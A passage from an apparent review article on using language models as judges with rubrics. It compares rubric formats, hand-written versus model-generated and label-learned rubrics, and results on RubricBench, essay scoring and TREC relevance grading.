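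The judges were GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and Llama 3.1 70B. Both models are old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current ones. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, instead of taking the most likely score. For example, 70% probability on a 4 and 30% on a 3 gives a score of 3.7.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau and used bootstrapping to test whether differences between rubrics were larger than chance would explain. They drew a new sample from the graded items, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference in tau. After doing this 1,000 times, they sorted the differences and took the 25th and 975th as the ends of a 95% interval. A difference was significant if the interval excluded zero. They used a wider interval when comparing three rubrics.

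The judges scored the criteria in three ways: all in one call, each in a separate call, and each in a separate call with an edited rubric. The edited rubric added background from the original raters' instructions, where available, and three examples with high, medium and low scores. The human raters' rubric stayed the same. The table compares the judges with human labels on the same criteria. The essay figures are averages over the criteria.

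| Material | Judge | One call | Separate calls | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, argument | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Essay, first passage | GPT-4o | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| Essay, second passage | GPT-4o | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Essay, argument | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Essay, first passage | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
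| Essay, second passage | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

GPT-4o judged essays significantly better with the edited rubric than with plain separate calls on all 13 criteria. For word choice in the argument essays, its agreement rose from 0.439 in one call to 0.452 in separate calls and 0.554 with the edited rubric, so nearly all of the gain came from the edited rubric's examples and background.

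Editing the rubric, by contrast, made Llama significantly better on two of the 13 criteria and significantly worse on three, with no significant change on the other eight. Llama started well ahead of GPT-4o on the argument essays, and editing only brought GPT-4o up to about the same level. Examples may therefore help most when a judge would otherwise misapply the scale.

On the instruction-following data, editing the rubric made little difference to either judge. Huynh and colleagues point out that the essay examples answered the same task as the essay being graded, under the same rubric, while the instruction-following examples came from other requests with other questions. Examples from a different request, such as a good recommendation letter when the judge is grading a table of rocks, don't help much.

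More description isn't always better, either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares detailed guidelines with short lists of keywords. Guidelines gave better agreement when the judge returned one overall score, but keywords usually did better when it scored several criteria. On a set of essays with six criteria, the best combination reached a quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.321. This paper varied the amount of description, while Huynh and colleagues added examples and background together. The two results are compatible if the examples caused most of the effect that Huynh and colleagues found. Examples inside criteria also helped slightly in ResearchRubrics.

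Separate calls were usually better than a single call, but the size of the benefit varied greatly. On essays, separate calls were significantly better in 17 of 26 comparisons and significantly worse in 4. All four of the worse results were with GPT-4o, and in three of them the criterion was one of the first two in the list. For the first passage essays, GPT-4o's agreement on content was 0.696 in a single call and 0.673 in a separate call, but its agreement on language, which came later in the list, was 0.595 in a single call and 0.627 in a separate call. Earlier verdicts in a single call may influence later ones.

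When the judges answered all the yes-or-no questions about instructions in a single call, agreement fell to only about 0.17 for both. Huynh and colleagues found that the judges put most of their probability on "yes" in these combined calls. With separate calls, the mix of answers was much closer to people's. Newer judges may be less prone to this bias toward yes, since those that Peng and colleagues tested did almost as well with combined calls as with separate ones, except on coding logs.

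### Why splitting a judgment can lower agreement

On the instruction-following data, GPT-4o scored higher with the holistic rubric and no examples (0.536) than with separate yes-or-no questions (0.464) or with all the questions in one call (0.167). Adding three examples raised the holistic score to 0.585, but the increase wasn't significant.

These figures aren't fully comparable, because the judge's overall scores are compared with people's overall scores, and its yes-or-no answers apparently with people's yes-or-no answers. Tau has a lower maximum when the human labels are yes or no. If people answer yes to a share p of the questions, and the judge gives every question a different probability and ranks every yes above every no, tau is √(2p(1 − p)). That is 0.71 when half the answers are yes and 0.50 when 85% are. A tau of 0.464 could therefore reflect quite good answers.

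Huynh and colleagues also compare the methods with the human labels held fixed. The next table shows how well each method matches people's *overall* scores. An essay counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. For instructions, the response with the larger share of yes answers counts as better.

| Material | Judge | Holistic | One call | Separate calls | Edited rubric |
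|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, argument | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.271 | 0.279 | 0.401 |
| Essay, first passage | GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| Essay, second passage | GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.585 | 0.644 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.340 | 0.474 | 0.459 |
| Essay, argument | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| Essay, first passage | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.700 | 0.674 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
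| Essay, second passage | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.666 | 0.592 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.470 | 0.183 | 0.421 | 0.424 |

Asking for an overall score worked better than separate calls in seven of the eight rows. The edited rubric did better than asking for an overall score in three rows, by at most 0.015. With these judges, splitting the judgment had no clear benefit for predicting people's overall scores and often made the predictions worse.

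Part of the loss comes from how the answers are combined. Suppose a user asks for a recipe in French, as a numbered list, with metric units. One response is a numbered list with metric units but is in English. Another is in French but uses cups and isn't numbered. The first meets two of the three criteria and the second only one, yet most people would prefer the second because the language matters more than the rest. Scoring by the share of yeses counts every criterion equally. Weights could correct this, although Qian and colleagues found that the choice of weights made little difference on their data.

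The essay rule loses information in another way. If one essay scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 and another scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, nearly everyone would call the first better, but under the rule neither wins. Huynh and colleagues chose the rule because it avoids arbitrary weights, and they describe the result as a lower bound on agreement. The more criteria there are, the more often neither essay will win, which may be one reason the argument essays, with five criteria instead of four, show the largest losses.

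The criteria may also differ from what people considered when they gave the overall score. The people who scored the argument essays overall were told to ignore spelling, punctuation and grammar, but the separate criteria, which come from a later project, include these "conventions". An essay with better ideas but more spelling mistakes could therefore get a higher overall score from people and still fail to win under the separate criteria, even if the judge made no errors.

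Human labels have the same problem. The three experts who graded the instruction-following responses gave both overall scores and yes-or-no answers, and the correlation between the two was only about 0.53 to 0.55 (tau). A judge that copied all the experts' yes-or-no answers would predict their overall scores no better than this. GPT-4o was already fairly close, at 0.474.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when the overall rubric is complex. Their evidence is that GPT-4o matched people better on four of the five criteria for the argument essays than on the overall score, whose rubric is the most complicated of the three. But Llama showed the opposite pattern with the same rubric. Its agreement with people was 0.576 on the overall score and at most 0.559 on any criterion, so the explanation might hold for GPT-4o but can't be a general rule.

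### Limits set by the human labels

Changing the judge's rubric can't make up for disagreement among the human raters. GPT-4o's tau with the human scores was 0.792 when all three experts gave a response the same overall score, 0.559 when two of the three agreed, and 0.220 when each gave a different score. All three agreed on only 26% of the responses. On the argument essays, however, GPT-4o did no better when the two human raters agreed than when they didn't.

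Judges can also share a standard that differs from people's, whatever the form of the rubric. In all seven sets of human scale ratings in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, whether they scored each criterion separately or the whole rubric at once. Stronger models and more reasoning didn't change this. In six of the seven sets, every judge in the comparison gave lower scores on average than people did.

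Some of this apparent strictness may come from how researchers prepare the labels. In one case, the judge's scores were 0.46 levels below the human labels when the researchers rounded half points up, and 0.23 below the raters' unrounded average. The difference disappeared when they rounded half points down.

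## Rubrics written by people and by models for the same task: RubricBench

A fair comparison between hand-written and generated rubrics needs both kinds for the same requests, one judge to apply them, and human labels that don't depend on either rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) comes close. It contains 1,147 preference pairs, each with a hand-written rubric. General chat makes up 37% of the pairs, coding and science 24% each, instruction following 9% and safety 7%.

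### Choosing the pairs and writing the criteria

The pairs come from existing collections such as HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, which apparently also supplied the labels. Most pairs in these collections are easy, so the researchers kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The request is complex, often with requirements that it doesn't state. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, for example.
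- The worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
- The final answer alone doesn't settle which response is better. To find such pairs, the researchers had judge models explain their evaluations and looked for at least two kinds of reasoning error.

Two experts then independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged their lists and removed anything subjective or inessential. The final rubrics have 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria, and most have 4 to 6.

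### Changing only the rubric

Each judge had to pick the better answer in every pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had generated from the request, and with the hand-written rubric. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Hand-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
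| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Across all seven judges, hand-written rubrics beat generated ones by 22 to 28 points. Generated rubrics gained less than 7 points over no rubric for every judge except DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored well below chance without a rubric.

Giving the models more attempts didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having a model revise its rubric changed its score by at most one point. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen hand-written criteria per request.

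Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the pairs. The people were right 92% of the time with the hand-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini-generated ones. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Accuracy therefore fell by about 30 points with generated rubrics, whether people or Gemini judged, but by only 7 to 9 points when Gemini replaced the people. This is good evidence that the content of the generated rubrics is a bigger problem than the judge's ability to apply them. But nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so the study doesn't show whether the generated rubrics were worse for people than having none.

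### What generated rubrics get wrong

One user asked for Java code that would convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format and "handle all the cases". Covering every case is unrealistic because the two systems organize data differently. The hand-written rubric requires an answer to acknowledge this problem, define which queries it supports and provide code for those. The generated rubric instead requires particular software libraries, a particular program design and support for "all the cases".

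Answer A presents a partial converter as complete. Answer B explains why a complete one is impossible and offers a limited version. B wins under the hand-written rubric, but under the generated rubric B fails for being incomplete and A wins.

Another user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalizes one that asks for the rate. In both cases, the model wrote criteria for fulfilling the request as worded, when a good answer had to question it.

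The same mistake lowers scores most on safety, where the right answer is often a refusal. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25% on the safety pairs with its own rubrics and 91% with the hand-written ones. The gap was 28 points on chat, 29 on coding, 19 on science and 11 on instruction following. The smaller gap on instruction following makes sense because those requests state most of their requirements openly. Safety accounts for less than a fifth of the overall gap because it has so few pairs.

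Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated and hand-written rubrics criterion by criterion, using a model to find matches. A generated criterion matches a hand-written one only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers. The table covers five methods of generating rubrics.

| Method | Criteria per request | Hand-written criteria recovered | Generated criteria without a match |
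|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Even the best method missed almost half of what the experts considered essential. The last column, which Zhang and colleagues call the "hallucination rate", is harder to interpret because a criterion can be sensible without appearing in the experts' short list. Suppose a hand-written rubric has 5 criteria, and a generated one contains an equivalent of each plus 10 others. The generated rubric covers everything in the hand-written one, but 10 of its 15 criteria (67%) have no match.

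Another RubricBench measurement suggests that most unmatched criteria are reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary individual criteria were. It gave the lowest rating, which was for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of hand-written ones. The difference is real but far smaller than one would expect from unmatched rates of around 70%. Extra criteria can still do harm if a judge counts them equally with the few that matter.

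Matching the experts' criteria more closely doesn't guarantee better verdicts. CheckEval recovered more of those criteria than OpenRubric and produced fewer that matched none of them, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower with CheckEval (53.8%) than with OpenRubric (57.8%).

Zhang and colleagues' version of Auto-Rubric, which reaches 56.8% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash, most likely uses generated rubrics rather than learned ones. They list it as a prompt, place it among the self-generated rubrics and mention no labels. The original method, from *Auto-Rubric* (2025), draws its criteria from preference pairs, and ModelScope, a platform that documents the method, advises against using it without labeled data.

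### Errors that remain with hand-written rubrics

Gemini 3 Flash still chose the wrong answer in about 15% of pairs when it had the hand-written rubric. Some of these errors have causes other than the judge, since people with the same rubrics were wrong on 8% of the smaller sample. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a polite email saying they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The preferred answer was a short reply, but the hand-written criteria about completeness favored a longer one with topics the user hadn't asked for.

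Zhang and colleagues describe four ways in which judges misapply a sound rubric, though they don't report how common each is. The clearest example involves a request to fix a function that places planets in a game or simulation. The rubric required a complete replacement for the function, but the judge treated this requirement as optional. It noted that one answer supplied only a patch, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

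Their other examples are less convincing. One rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. Answer A was a screenplay about a fictional player. Answer B named a real player but put him in college football, and it wasn't a screenplay. The judge decided that neither met the NFL requirement and chose A because it met four of the five criteria. Counting criteria was reasonable because the rubric has no weights or ranking, though Zhang and colleagues object that it changes the priorities the experts intended.

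In a third example, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie using a criterion of its own. In a fourth, neither answer to the SQL request was acceptable, and the judge chose the one that would at least compile. The published judging prompt requires a choice between A and B, so the judge couldn't declare a tie or reject both. These cases resemble the conflicts in TradeoffBench, where the criteria don't determine a winner. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking binding criteria or adding weights, which would prevent some of these errors.

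### How much of the gap carries over to ordinary answers

Judges score low on RubricBench without a rubric partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Suppose a judge is right on 870 of 1,000 ordinary pairs. If a filter keeps all 130 pairs the judge gets wrong and only 160 of those it gets right, its score falls to 55%. RubricBench's filters worked less directly, by favoring pairs in which length, formatting or tone would mislead a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 38.8% suggests that they succeeded, since a judge guessing at random would score about 50%.

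Sun and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on both kinds of data. The table shows its accuracy on RubricBench and its average accuracy across three less heavily filtered benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench). The team had no hand-written rubrics for those three.

| Data | No rubric | Its own rubric | Hand-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 55.2% | 59.0% | 83.1% |
| Three other benchmarks | 87.0% | 78.5% | Not tested |

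On the other benchmarks, the judge did well without a rubric and worse when it wrote its own. A likely reason is that its overall impression of an answer is usually right on ordinary pairs, so replacing that impression with a few generic criteria loses information. On RubricBench, the overall impression is often wrong, so replacing it loses less information.

The gap between generated and hand-written rubrics must also be smaller on these benchmarks than the 24.1-point gap on RubricBench in this study, because even a perfect score with hand-written rubrics would be only 21.5 points above 78.5%. The real gap could be much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

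Even on RubricBench, the benefit of a generated rubric over none is doubtful. Sun and colleagues tested five judges, two of which did better with their own rubrics and three worse. The judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with one. GPT-4o mini scored 56.1% without a rubric in this study, but 40.2% in an earlier one by Zhang and colleagues that used a nearly identical prompt. With 1,147 pairs, chance can't explain a 16-point difference, so some detail of the setup must matter a great deal. The advantage of hand-written rubrics on these pairs is much more certain, because it is large in both studies.

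### Rubrics that models design for a whole task

RubricBench tests criteria for individual requests. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked models to write a rubric for a whole type of task, which is easier. Their test, GER-Eval, covers conversations, replies to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote rubrics and then applied them.

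The models produced five to seven criteria each time, given only a description of the task. On average, 78% of their distinct criteria matched one that people had used for the same data. In RubricBench, only 24 to 46% of generated criteria did. The stricter matching there explains some of the difference, but the tasks also differ. Almost anyone would list coherence as a quality of a good summary, but it takes more thought to realize that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, which is one of Zhang and colleagues' examples of an unstated requirement.

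Siro and colleagues had each model score the same outputs with and without examples in the prompt. Averaged over all models and datasets, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time when models used their own rubrics and 71% when they used human ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that models apply their own rubrics more reliably than human ones.

They also had models apply one another's rubrics. With GPT-4o's criteria for conversations, Krippendorff's alpha between models ranged from 0.39 to 0.78, depending on the criterion. With its criteria for biomedical summaries, alpha ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the models barely agreed. The low agreement may be due more to the judges than to the rubrics. Even with human rubrics, the models' scores correlated with people's at only −0.09 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on conversations.

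GER-Eval shows that models can name sensible qualities to grade by. It compares models' scores with people's only for the human rubrics, so it does not show that grading by the qualities models name brings their scores closer to human labels.

### Newer generators on the same pairs

Generators have become much more elaborate since RubricBench appeared. Rubricon, which Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) introduced in October 2026, tests criteria on example answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. It calculates an "edge" for each criterion c:

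edge(c) = share of strong-model answers that meet c − share of weak-model answers that meet c

If 80% of the strong model's answers meet a criterion and 30% of the weak model's do, its edge is 0.50. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one with the highest average edge. Further steps then add criteria:

1. The model takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
2. It adds any stated requirement that the rubric doesn't cover.
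3. It writes deliberately bad answers, looks for their faults and adds criteria for those the rubric misses.
4. It writes an answer intended to meet every criterion, then adds criteria for whatever that answer still lacks.

Finally, Rubricon removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could meet. Tkachenko and colleagues ran the adding and removing steps twice. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes the stronger model's answers are better.

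On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, including HealthBench, the researchers ranked answers from eight models by their scores under the generated rubrics and again by their scores under the expert ones. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.428 for Rubricon, 0.364 for its selected first draft and 0.393 for the best rival method. For two of these benchmarks, the generator also received experts' reasoning or sample answers. *RubricRAG* (2026), which tests other generators, found correlations of 0.33 to 0.55 between scores under generated and human rubrics. Answers that score higher under generated rubrics therefore tend to score higher under expert ones, but with many exceptions.

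Rubricon scored 59.8% on RubricBench, and five rival methods scored between 52.4% and 59.3%. These figures exclude every comparison in which the two answers' scores differed by 0.10 or less. About half of Rubricon's comparisons were excluded, and the share varied by method. The last column of the table gives an estimate of each method's accuracy on all comparisons, assuming a coin toss decides the excluded ones.

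| Generator | Accuracy on counted comparisons | Share counted | Estimated accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 59.8% | 51% | 55.0% |
| Coding agent (Codex) | 59.3% | 46% | 54.3% |
| RRD | 58.7% | 56% | 54.9% |
| OpenRubrics | 57.5% | 62% | 54.6% |

RRD is Shen and colleagues' method of splitting criteria, which produced the overlong rubric for a short sales email. By this estimate, the four methods are practically equal. Even in the published figures, Rubricon's half-point lead is well within the standard error of 1.9 points.

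Rubricon's edge may be a poor guide on these pairs. GPT-5.1's answers are probably longer and more polished than those of a small 2024 model, so criteria that reward polish will have a high edge, but in many RubricBench pairs the more polished answer is the worse one.

Tkachenko and colleagues didn't test RubricBench's hand-written rubrics in the same setup, and their judge scored each answer separately, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 85%. Deng, Huang and Zhao (November 2026) make a direct comparison in *From Cases to Criteria*. They held out 230 pairs and let their generator consult the hand-written rubrics for 917 other requests. The generator looks for past criteria that test a similar requirement, even on another subject. For example, a restaurant criterion about including the service charge can help with a request for a hotel within a total budget.

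The judge scored 47.0% with no rubric and 47.1% with rubrics that Qwen3.7-flash wrote from the request alone, so those rubrics made almost no difference. It scored 53.3% when Qwen3.7-flash wrote them with help from past rubrics, and 75.1% with the hand-written ones.

A newer generator, Qwen3.8-flash, raised the score for rubrics written from the request alone to 54.9%, and giving it past rubrics added only one point. Its criteria covered 53% of the hand-written ones, up from 40%, but the share of its criteria that matched no hand-written one also rose, from 59% to 71%. Covering more of what the experts wanted seems to have mattered more here than avoiding extra criteria. The score was still 19 points below that of the hand-written rubrics.

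Past rubrics helped more on HealthBench, where all the requests concern health. There, Deng and colleagues measured how often the better of two answers scored higher, counting ties as failures. It did so 40.0% of the time with rubrics that Qwen3.7-flash wrote from the request alone, 52.0% when the model could consult physicians' rubrics for other conversations, and 56.1% with the physicians' own rubrics.

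## Rubrics learned from human labels: essays, search results and preference pairs

Deng and colleagues' generator could use rubrics that people had written for other requests, but it was never given the grades people had assigned to answers. A learned rubric starts from such grades. People who score essays often prepare in a similar way, by scoring a few samples, discussing where they differ and agreeing on how to read the guidelines. A judge that gets only the guidelines misses this step, so researchers have had models read graded examples and write down the rules that seem to explain the grades.

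If such rules raise agreement, they may do so by stating the intended standard more clearly than the hand-written rubric did. They may also describe a habit of these particular raters, such as forgiving an essay without paragraphs, or correct a fault of one judge, such as scoring everything a point too low. All three help on similar data, but only a clearer standard is likely to help with other raters and judges.

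### Essays: rewriting the rubric where scores differ

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, used 200 essays with human scores, 100 for training and 100 for validation. Their method has five steps:

1. The model scores the validation essays with a starting rubric, and a program calculates quadratic weighted kappa against the human scores.
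2. The model scores ten training essays and explains each score.
3. The same model receives the rubric, the ten essays, its explanations, its scores and the human scores, and writes a new rubric.
4. The model scores the validation essays again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if kappa has risen.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run ten times in all.

The researchers ran this three times from each of three starting rubrics: the official scoring guide, a simplified version of it, and one sentence that only asks for a rating of the content on the given scale. They tested the resulting rubrics on other essays from the same collections. These were 179 ASAP essays on a single topic, scored from 1 to 6, and 1,100 TOEFL11 essays by learners of English, graded low, medium or high. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa.

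| Starting rubric | ASAP, original | ASAP, refined | TOEFL11, original | TOEFL11, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official guide | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified guide | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The one-sentence rubric ended up best on both datasets, ASAP and TOEFL11. The experiment covered five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Next-80B. A refined rubric beat the official guide for four of the models on ASAP, by up to 0.47, and for two on TOEFL11, by up to 0.19. Harada and colleagues suggest that refinement helped less on TOEFL11 because its three broad levels produce fewer errors to learn from.

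GPT-4.1 expanded the single sentence for ASAP into a long document with key evidence in bold, a summary table at the end, and rules that tie an observation to a score. Such a rule might read, "If the essay takes a position but gives only one vague reason, assign 2." The official guide instead lists typical features of each level. For example, an essay at the lowest level has few or vague details and is awkward and fragmented, so the grader must decide how to score an essay that is vague but well written.

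The gain on ASAP may have little to do with recognizing better essays, because quadratic weighted kappa also falls when a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. Suppose people give 20% of essays a 3, 60% a 4 and 20% a 5. A judge that puts every essay in the right order but scores each one two points too low has a kappa of 0.17. If it scores each one only one point too low, kappa is 0.44. A judge could make most of the jump in the bottom row of the table just by raising every score one point. Harada and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, which would show whether the order of the essays improved too.

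The comparison with the official guide is also uneven. The guide was written for human raters, who can discuss sample essays, but the judge received it without any samples, while the refined rubric contains information from 200 scored essays. A fairer comparison would add some of those essays to the official guide as examples. A similar change helped GPT-4o in Huynh and colleagues' experiments.

### Search: rules for each grade of relevance

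Search researchers have long relied on TREC, a series of evaluations in which assessors at the US standards agency NIST grade how well passages answer a query. In its Deep Learning tracks, a passage gets 0 if it is irrelevant, 1 if it is related but contains no answer, 2 if it has some answer, and 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. Researchers use these grades to rank competing search systems.

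A judge can therefore match people by giving single passages the same grades, or by producing grades that rank the systems in the same order. Results for these two kinds of agreement differ so much that quoting one as evidence of the other is misleading.

In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) learn rules for each grade from 0 to 3. They sample query-passage pairs with equal numbers of each grade, and OpenAI's o1 generates explanations of why each pair might have received its grade. The model then turns these explanations into rules under five headings: intent alignment, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. The rules are final after three rounds, and a Llama model uses them to grade passages.

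There are two good hand-written comparators. UMBRELA is a single prompt that reproduces the method behind Microsoft Bing's relevance labels. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, instead have the judge grade four fixed criteria from 0 to 3 in separate calls:

- Exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query.
- Topicality: whether it is about the whole query rather than a single word of it.
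- Coverage: how much of the passage deals with the query.
- Contextual fit: whether it provides relevant background.

A final call receives the four grades and returns one overall grade.

The next table uses Kendall's tau to show how closely each method reproduces the official order of the systems. The systems are ranked by nDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of a system's first ten results. LLMJudge is a set of labels from the 2023 track.

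| Collection | Judge | TRUE (learned) | UMBRELA (hand-written) | Four criteria (hand-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.856 |
| TREC 2020 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.927 |
| LLMJudge | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.946 | 0.952 |
| TREC 2019 | Llama 3 8B | 0.921 | 0.894 | 0.871 |
| TREC 2020 | Llama 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| LLMJudge | Llama 3 8B | 0.556 | 0.931 | 0.952 |

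The learned rules beat both hand-written methods in only one row. They do much worse on LLMJudge, although part of that gap may come from differences in the data. Dewan and colleagues matched passages by their text and used 6,327 pairs, while Farzi and Dietz used about 4,400.

On single labels, TRUE scores higher than the four criteria. Its kappa on LLMJudge is 0.20 over the four grades, compared with 0.18 for the four criteria, calculated from Farzi and Dietz's counts. When the grades are merged into the upper two and the lower two, the kappas are 0.39 for TRUE and 0.27 for the four criteria. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Farzi and Dietz's come from the small Llama model and Dewan and colleagues don't name the model behind theirs. Still, nothing in them suggests that TRUE's poor system rankings come from worse single labels.

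Farzi and Dietz's results show how a judge can grade poorly but still rank systems well. Only 39% of the judge's grades were right, yet its ranking of systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the official one. It was off by two or more grades in 1,009 cases, and 92.2% of these errors were too generous. If a judge is about equally generous to every system, the scores change but the order doesn't. Errors that favor some systems over others distort the ranking more, even if there are fewer of them.

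The good rankings don't seem to come from splitting relevance into four criteria. With the small Llama model on LLMJudge, the topicality grade alone gave a tau of 0.955, compared with 0.952 for all four criteria.

TRUE's rules work with judges other than the model that wrote them: o1 wrote them, and Llama models applied them. But Dewan and colleagues don't report how many labeled pairs o1 saw, or whether they excluded those pairs from the test. If the test did include them, the effect was probably small, because a short set of general rules can't store thousands of grades.

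### Search rules written as programs

Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, go further and remove the judge. In their method, ExecJudges, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three short Python programs for each search topic. Each program answers four yes-or-no questions about a passage: whether it is on the subject, contains some answer, contains the exact answer, and is dedicated to the query. A fixed formula based on NIST's definitions converts the answers into a grade:

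- 0 if the passage is off the subject.
- 1 if it is on the subject but has no answer.
- 3 if it has the exact answer and is dedicated to the query.
- 2 otherwise.

The final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one passage says that the organization adopted its name in 1878 but doesn't give the founding date. The programs graded it 1, 0 and 1. The average, 0.67, rounds down to 0, which is also the grade NIST's assessor gave.

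The basic version uses no labels from the topic. Claude gets the official definitions, the usual share of each grade and labeled passages from a few other topics. In a second version, ExecJudges-L, the researchers add as many as 16 labeled passages from the topic, spread across the grades, and tell Claude to write general rules rather than rules that refer to the passages' wording. They tested both versions on other passages for the same topics. They also gave the same 16 labels to Claude Sonnet 5.5 as examples, a kind of control the essay study lacked. The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

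| Collection | Programs, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, no labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2020 | 0.483 | 0.649 | 0.496 | 0.531 |
| TREC 2021 | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.635 | 0.713 |
| TREC 2022 | 0.549 | 0.702 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.679 | 0.678 |

On the TREC passages, turning the labels into rules raised agreement more than showing Sonnet the labels as examples. On Robust04 and TREC-COVID, which have longer documents, Sonnet did better than the rules, with or without labels. Agichtein and colleagues also ran Sonnet with the hand-written UMBRELA prompt. ExecJudges-L agreed with people significantly more than Sonnet with this prompt on TREC 2022. It scored lower on Robust04 (0.442 against 0.500) and TREC-COVID (0.661 against 0.693), but neither difference was significant.

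These results somewhat overstate how much 16 labels can do. The researchers had to know the grades before choosing the passages so that they could spread the labels across the grades. When they instead took the three passages that BM25 ranked highest, alpha changed by at most 0.031, which could be chance. Four labels, one from each grade, gave more than half of the full gain, so the small number of labels isn't the main reason for the small change. Someone starting a new topic would first have to find a clear example of each grade.

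The programs ranked the search systems with a tau of 0.87 to 0.91 without labels from the topic, and 0.93 to 0.94 with 16 labels. These values are high, but even a crude method that graded passages by the similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.85 on two collections, although its agreement on single labels was low. All automatic methods did worse at ordering the ten best systems, which is often what researchers most want to know.

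Programs cost 17 to 49 cents per topic to write, which is less than listwise grading by Sonnet once a topic has more than about 200 to 350 documents. They are also easy to inspect, and their errors are easy to trace. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for phrases such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage used none of these phrases but explained the idea by comparing gaps in a wall's insulation to a bridge. The programs gave it 0, while NIST's assessor gave it 2.

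The researchers also tried four ways of using labeled errors to correct the programs, and none raised agreement on other passages. Any method that revises a rubric to fix particular mistakes may have the same problem. Harada and colleagues guard against it by discarding revisions that don't help on the validation essays, but a topic with only 16 labels leaves little data for this check.

### Preference pairs: criteria that explain a choice

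A preference pair shows which answer people liked better but not why. Auto-Rubric, the method whose label-free version scored 56.8% on RubricBench, has a model propose the reasons. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe it in four steps:

1. Given one pair, the model writes criteria that would explain the preference.
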